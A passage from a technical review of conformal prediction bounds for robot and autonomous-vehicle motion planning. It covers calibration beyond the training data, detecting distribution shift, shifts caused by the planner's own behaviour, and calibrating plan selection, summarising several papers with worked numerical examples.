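These differences are too large to be luck, but the robot was often slower with LUCCa. In the passage it took an average of 505 steps to reach the goal, compared with 367 in the few uncalibrated runs that got there. Marques and Berenson compared LUCCa only with the uncalibrated model, so it isn't clear how much of the benefit a single factor from the new data would have achieved without local calibration.

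LUCCa's guarantee covers the first planning step and extends to later ones only for linear motion models and under further assumptions about the controller. Rescaling the spread at every step also makes the prediction regions grow quickly, so the planner looked only eight steps, or 0.4 seconds, ahead. LUCCa needs a Gaussian predictor, but engineers could use the same kind of tree to choose regions for separate CQR corrections. The data requirement is harder to meet, because someone has to drive on the ice before the bound is valid there.

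### Planning beyond the training data

*Safety Beyond the Training Data* (Srinivasan, Leeman and Chou, February 2026) describes a controller that can leave the region its calibration data cover. It weights each calibration example by ρ^distance, where ρ is between 0 and 1 and the distance is measured from the planned state and control, so nearby examples count most. As in *Pixels to Proofs*, a network trained with a Gaussian likelihood predicts an ellipsoid for the error, but here the weighted scores set its size. The planner keeps the resulting tube clear of obstacles and favors paths close to its data. After every step, the controller adds the error it just observed to the calibration set.

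The method assumes that the error distribution changes gradually, so that the total variation distance between the distributions at two points grows by at most a fixed amount per unit of distance between the points. A sudden patch of ice violates this assumption. Even where it holds, the guaranteed coverage falls with each step of a plan. Suppose the total variation distance grows by at most 0.2 per unit and the weighted calibration examples lie 0.1 units away on average. Coverage at each step can then fall short by 2 × 0.2 × 0.1, or 4 percentage points. Over a 15-step plan, the shortfall can reach 60 points. Subtracting this and the 10 per cent allowed for ordinary misses leaves a guarantee of 30 per cent. Another term, for the width of the tube, lowers the guarantee further.

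A smaller ρ reduces the shortfall by ignoring distant examples, but it can make the bound infinite. With a miss rate of 0.1/15 per step, the bound is finite only if the calibration weights add up to at least 149, where an example at the planned point has weight 1. If the planned point is far from the data, thousands of examples may not reach that total.

In one set of simulations, a car had to cross an area with unfamiliar steering and acceleration. It failed in none of 10 runs with the full method, in one with a bound of the same shape everywhere, and in two with no bounds. For a quadcopter, Srinivasan and colleagues blended the learned ellipsoid with a fixed sphere to make the bound less cautious. The quadcopter then succeeded in 8 of 10 runs, compared with 4 of 10 without bounds. With 10 runs each, chance could explain either difference.

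In another test, when the car entered unfamiliar territory, its prediction errors at first fell outside the ellipsoids and moved back inside only as new data arrived. They moved back faster when there were fewer old calibration examples, presumably because the new ones then made up more of the total. The guarantee was weakest just after the car left familiar territory, when it had no errors from the new area to learn from.

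### Why detection comes late

A vehicle can check for a shift in its inputs before it observes any outcomes, using the same classifier that estimates the weights. If the classifier can distinguish recent situations from recorded ones better than chance, the mix of situations has changed. This check would flag harmless changes, such as the repainted buses, and would miss ice that does not affect the inputs.

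A change in the errors can be detected only by observing outcomes. Barber and colleagues mention sequential tests of exchangeability, which use conformal prediction to detect when new data stop resembling the old. A simple version for a 90 per cent bound starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it by 3.16 after every miss and by 0.76 after every hit. While the miss rate is 10 per cent, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 3.16 + 0.9 × 0.76 = 1, so the stake has at most a 1 per cent chance of ever reaching 100. Reaching 100 is therefore good evidence of a shift.

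If the errors have doubled and the miss rate is 31.6 per cent, the stake reaches 100 after about 26 outcomes, of which about eight are misses. This is close to the best case, because the multipliers are tuned to exactly this shift and the calculation assumes that outcomes are independent and arrive without delay.

A shift confined to one situation takes much longer to detect from the overall miss rate. If errors double in only one situation out of 20, the overall rate rises from 10 to 11.1 per cent, and even a test tuned to that rate needs about 7,300 outcomes. Monitoring the affected situation separately would take about 520 outcomes in total, but the engineers would have to know which one to monitor. A fleet can collect outcomes sooner by pooling them, but its vehicles still have to experience the misses before the test can detect the shift.

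## When the planner changes the data

A calibrated bound can become wrong even if the roads, the weather and the drivers stay the same, because the planner affects the prediction errors. Other drivers react to the vehicle's movements, and a planner that compares many plans tends to choose one whose risk it has underestimated.

### How a margin changes the errors

Suppose engineers record approaches to the junction with a cautious ego vehicle, which keeps a 4-metre margin around the forecast position of every other car. Oncoming drivers have little to react to, so their cars are easy to predict, and calibration gives a bound of 1 metre. When the planner uses this bound as its margin, it starts turning through tighter gaps, and some oncoming drivers brake or swerve. The forecast errors grow, and a bound of 2.5 metres is needed for the new drives. If the engineers recalibrate, the planner becomes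 more cautious again, drivers react less, and the bound is larger than necessary.

In this invented example, the necessary bound is 3 metres minus half the margin in use.

| Round | Margin in use (m) | Bound that the resulting drives need (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 2.50 |
| 3 | 2.50 | 1.75 |
| 4 | 1.75 | 2.13 |

The margin eventually settles at 2 metres, but until then it is too small in every second round. If each extra metre of margin lowered the necessary bound by more than a metre, the margin would swing further from 2 metres each round instead of settling.

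Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, call this effect endogenous distribution shift. They prove that repeated calibration converges if the sensitivity of the drives to the margin, multiplied by the sensitivity of the calibrated bound to the drives, is less than 1. In the example, this product is 0.5. They also mix the new bound with 10 to 20 per cent of the old margin to damp the swings.

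The experiments simulated cars crossing a circle towards roughly opposite sides. Only the ego vehicle used a margin in the two-car runs, but every car used one in the three-car runs. One-time calibration used 1,000 runs, and repeated calibration split the same number into four rounds of 250.

| Cars | Calibration | Forecasts outside the bound | Runs with a collision | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
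| 2 | None | – | 43.0% | 57.0% |
| 2 | Once | 0.3% | 0% | 90.5% |
| 2 | Repeated | 12.4% | 0.5% | 96.5% |
| 2 | Repeated, with retraining of the forecaster | 4.1% | 1.5% | 97.0% |
| 3 | None | – | 35.2% | 24.5% |
| 3 | Once | 40.4% | 2.3% | 88.5% |
| 3 | Repeated | 11.0% | 1.0% | 87.5% |
| 3 | Repeated, with retraining of the forecaster | 7.1% | 0% | 97.0% |

The allowed miss rate was 15 per cent with two cars and 10 per cent with three. One-time calibration was therefore too cautious with two cars and far too optimistic with three. The reason may be how the other cars' paths changed. In the two-car runs, the other car strayed less from its reference path after the ego vehicle adopted its margin, but when all three cars adopted margins, the others strayed about three times as far as before.

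The 0.3 per cent is weaker evidence than it looks, because Binny and Dixit calibrated each bound to hold throughout a run but counted misses among individual forecasts. The miss rate among forecasts should be lower than the share of runs with a miss, even without a shift. For the same reason, the 12.4 per cent could correspond to misses in more than 15 per cent of runs.

Convergence wasn't assured either. With three cars and no retraining, the bounds started changing again when Binny and Dixit ran more than four rounds.

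### Changing the policy in limited steps

Repeated calibration offers no guarantee before the bound settles. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) provides a guarantee for every round by limiting how much the margin can change from one round to the next.

Let r be the present margin, r′ the next one and q the bound calibrated on drives with margin r. Their argument has two parts. A change of plan can move the other agents by at most a constant times the size of the change, and a change of margin can alter the plan by at most another constant times |r′ − r|. If κ now stands for the product of these constants, switching to r′ can increase any forecast error by at most κ × |r′ − r|. The next margin is therefore large enough if

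r′ ≥ q + κ × |r′ − r|.

When the drives need less than the present margin, the smallest solution is

r′ = (q + κr) / (1 + κ).

In the junction example, r = 4, q = 1 and κ = 0.5, so the next margin is (1 + 2) / 1.5 = 2 metres. Drives with that margin need exactly 2 metres, so the planner reaches the stable value without using a margin that is too small. It takes one step only because the invented drivers react exactly as strongly as κ allows. If they reacted less, the margin would shrink more gradually.

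The rule requires κ to be below 1, and the convergence proof requires it to be below 1/3. Engineers must also know a safe starting margin.

The most doubtful assumption is that reactions are gradual. A driver deciding whether to yield may switch from braking to accelerating because the ego vehicle arrives a fraction of a second later. A planner can also switch from passing behind a car to passing in front of it when its margin grows by a centimetre. The constants would have to be very large to cover such switches, which would push κ above 1. They also grow with the horizon. If a small difference in a pedestrian's position can grow by 10 per cent per step, one factor in the formula is about 1,160 after 50 steps, compared with 50 if differences don't grow. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues suggest that engineers can estimate the constants from data, but the guarantee then depends on the estimates.

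They tested the rule in a simulation of a car and a pedestrian who moves away from it, with a forecaster that ignores this reaction. The target coverage was 90 per cent, and each round used 1,000 runs. The margin shrank from its starting value to about 0.78 in the simulation's units, and coverage stayed on target. When they instead used the latest calibrated bound as the next margin, coverage fell almost to zero in the early rounds and recovered once the margin stabilised. A bound calibrated only once, without interaction, stayed at about 0.54 and gave coverage close to zero.

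A second test, with one drone flying among five others, shows how the rule works but hardly tests whether it is needed. The margin started at 8 metres, the first calibration gave about 1.31 metres, and κ was 0.6, so the next margin was (1.31 + 0.6 × 8) / 1.6 ≈ 3.8 metres. After five rounds it was about 1 metre. No collisions occurred under any of the rules, including those without the safeguard. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues attribute this to the other drones' training among drones that avoid collisions, which meant they barely changed their behaviour.

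The method also needs many runs per round, because it requires 95 per cent confidence in each calibration set. With 200 runs and a 10 per cent miss rate, it uses the third-largest score. For a 1 per cent miss rate, it needs about 15,000 runs per round.

### Estimating reactions during the drive

In *Robust Conformal Prediction for Adaptive Motion Planning Among Interactive Agents*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Prashar (2024) instead adjusts the bound during operation. The planner compares its earlier forecasts with how the other cars actually moved. If a car's error exceeds a threshold, the planner treats that car as reacting and enlarges the region around it.

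To decide by how much, the planner needs the error distribution for reacting cars, but a single car supplies too few errors to estimate one. Prashar therefore assumes that interaction divides every calibration score by

1 − 0.2 × e^(−d²/128),

where d is the distance to the ego vehicle in metres. This raises the scores by 14 per cent at 8 metres and by 25 per cent as the distance approaches zero. The planner estimates the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, between the original and the raised scores. It then uses a stricter quantile that covers every distribution within that divergence.

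The formula is a guess about drivers, not a measurement. If it were exact, enlarging the bound by the same percentage would be enough without the stricter quantile. Lindemann and colleagues cite a related result in which guaranteed coverage falls as the divergence between normal and plan-dependent behaviour grows.

Prashar tested the planner in simulated traffic with a target coverage of 80 per cent.

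| Bound | Coverage | Average size | Time in a collision or off the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 70% | 0.50 m | 22% |
| Estimated shift | 77% | 0.52 m | 16% |
| Constant worst-case correction | 93% | 0.73 m | 24% |

The estimated shift recovered most of the lost coverage with only slightly larger regions. The worst-case correction had the best coverage but led to the worst driving, because its regions often left no free path and the vehicle went off the road. But Prashar also changed the other cars' speeds by up to 20 per cent and added new cars every four seconds, so the results don't isolate the effect of other cars reacting to the ego vehicle.

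### Using what engineers know about the planner

Engineers know how their own planner has changed, though they can't know in advance how a hard winter will change traffic. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) uses knowledge of the planner's change to calculate the likelihood ratio between a new policy and a safe baseline exactly, whereas other weighting methods must estimate it.

Weighting could also help at the junction if the quantile model's inputs include the ego vehicle's action and drivers respond to that action in the same way whichever planner chose it. A new planner then changes only the mix of situations. Suppose the old planner edged forward in 1 per cent of approaches and the new one does so in 20 per cent. Each recorded approach in which the old planner edged forward gets a weight of 20, and each of the others gets about 0.81. By the usual rule of thumb, 1,000 weighted calibration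 approaches are then about as informative as 215 unweighted ones. As with the icy roads, weighting can't help if the old planner never edged forward.

### Choosing the plan that looks safest

Choosing among plans can invalidate a bound even if no other agent reacts to the choice. Many planners generate a set of candidate plans, predict the outcome of each and choose the best. The problem arises when each candidate has its own prediction, for example of where that plan's controls would take the robot. If every candidate relies on the same forecast of an oncoming car, they all share one prediction region, and choosing between them doesn't change the chance that the car leaves it.

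Suppose a planner compares 20 candidate plans, each with a 95 per cent bound, and the bounds fail independently. The chance that at least one bound fails is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent. If the planner picked a plan at random, that plan's bound would fail only 5 per cent of the time. But the planner picks the plan that looks best, and a plan can look good because its prediction is too optimistic.

In an extreme case, the planner chooses the plan with the highest predicted clearance from 20 plans that would all pass the nearest obstacle at a distance of 1 metre. Each prediction has an independent Gaussian error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.5 metres. For any plan fixed in advance, subtracting 0.82 metres from the prediction gives a lower bound that holds with probability 95 per cent. For the chosen plan, the prediction overestimates the clearance by 0.93 metres on average,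 and the bound fails 64 per cent of the time, because it fails whenever any of the 20 bounds fails. If one plan were several metres better than the rest, the planner would choose it regardless of the errors, and its bound would fail only about 5 per cent of the time.

Decision theorists call this the optimizer's curse. *SAFER* (2026), a paper on a driving planner, notes that a model with no bias for any individual candidate still overestimates the selected one. According to *Search or Scoring?* (2026), when errors are large compared with the real differences between plans, the candidate that looks best is usually the one the model overestimates most, and comparing more candidates stops helping.

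Ordinary calibration doesn't correct for this if its scores come from plans that a human or another controller chose. A plan that the planner picks for its high predicted clearance tends to have a high score, so it is not exchangeable with those plans and the rank argument fails.

*JEPA-Shield*, the November 2026 parking planner whose bounds cover vehicles with trailers, states this limitation. Its guarantee is "not simultaneous over all candidates examined by the planner", and applies to the final plan only if that plan is exchangeable with the calibration examples. The researchers calibrated on 1,000 recorded action sequences from experts and controllers, but the planner samples 960 to 3,840 candidates per planning cycle, depending on the task, and averages them, giving better ones more weight.

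None of the 288 trials had a collision or other violation, which is compatible with a true violation rate of up to about 1 per cent per trial. The selection effect therefore did no visible harm, but the trials don't establish the tube's coverage for selected plans, because a vehicle can leave its predicted tube without hitting anything.

### Calibrating the whole selection procedure

Chang and Ahmed (2026), in *Barrier Function Conformal Safety Clearance Certification with CVaR for Driving Trajectory Selection*, solve the selection problem by calibrating only the plans that the planner chooses:

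1. Fix the entire procedure, including how it generates candidates, predicts traffic, ranks the plans and falls back if none is suitable.
2. Run it on each calibration drive, without access to what happened next, and record the plan it selects.
3. Compute the score, which is the selected plan's predicted clearance minus its actual clearance from the recorded traffic.
4. Take the k-th smallest score as the correction, as in CQR.
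5. On a new drive, subtract the correction from the selected plan's predicted clearance.

The result is a lower bound on the clearance. The same selection procedure produces every score, so the calibration data already include any optimism it introduces. If the drives are exchangeable, so are the scores, and the rank argument applies again. In the example with 20 equal plans, the correction would rise from 0.82 to about 1.40 metres, and the selected plan's bound would hold 95 per cent of the time.

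Chang and Ahmed tested this on 300 recorded drives from Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore, half for calibration and half for testing. For each drive, the planner chose among 15 four-second plans. They compared the clearance in a single predicted future with a more cautious measure, the average clearance over the worst tenth of many predicted futures.

| Predicted clearance | Allowed miss rate | Correction | Coverage | Plans with a guaranteed clearance of zero or more |
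|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single future | 10% | 1.43 m | 93.3% | 68.7% |
| Worst tenth | 10% | 0.03 m | 96.7% | 87.3% |
| Single future | 5% | 3.66 m | 96.7% | 40.7% |
| Worst tenth | 5% | 0.24 m | 97.3% | 84.0% |

Both versions met their targets, but the cautious prediction needed almost no correction and could certify many more plans. The corrections also cover ordinary forecast errors, and Chang and Ahmed don't compare them with corrections from unselected plans, so the size of the selection effect in real traffic remains unknown.

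The guarantee limits the share of all plans that are both certified and unsafe, so the share of certified plans that are unsafe can be higher. At a 10 per cent miss rate, if 68.7 per cent of plans are certified, up to 14.6 per cent of those could be unsafe. The rates in the test were much lower. One of 103 certified plans overlapped another road user with the single prediction, and three of 131 did with the cautious prediction.

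A certificate is valid only for the selection rule that the engineers calibrated. On the same 300 drives, a rule based on predicted clearance and the planner's original rule selected different plans about 90 per cent of the time, so the engineers could not use one rule's correction for the other.

To allow any selection rule, engineers can score each drive by the largest overestimate among its candidates. The bound then holds for every candidate at once, but the correction can be larger than necessary. If one of the 20 plans in the example were clearly the best, calibrating the selected plan would require a correction of 0.82 metres, while covering all 20 would still require 1.40 metres.

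In *Perceive With Confidence*, Mei, Dixit and colleagues (2025) take a similar approach for a walking robot that detects obstacles indoors. They score each of about 400 calibration environments by how much the detected obstacles must be enlarged to cover the real ones from every sampled viewpoint. The result holds for whichever of those viewpoints the planner sends the robot to, but only because furniture, unlike a driver, doesn't react to the robot.

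Chang and Ahmed's test has the same limitation, since the recorded road users couldn't respond to the new planner's plan. Their guarantee also covers only one planning decision per drive. They tried a related, uncalibrated rule in simulations with continual replanning, and it made no clear difference to safety.

To extend the guarantee to continual driving, engineers would have to calibrate the fixed planner over complete drives. If people nearby could react to the car during those drives, the scores would reflect both their reactions and the planner's selection of plans. After calibration, the engineers would have to leave the planner unchanged, because using the new correction to choose different plans would create a new policy that needs its own calibration.
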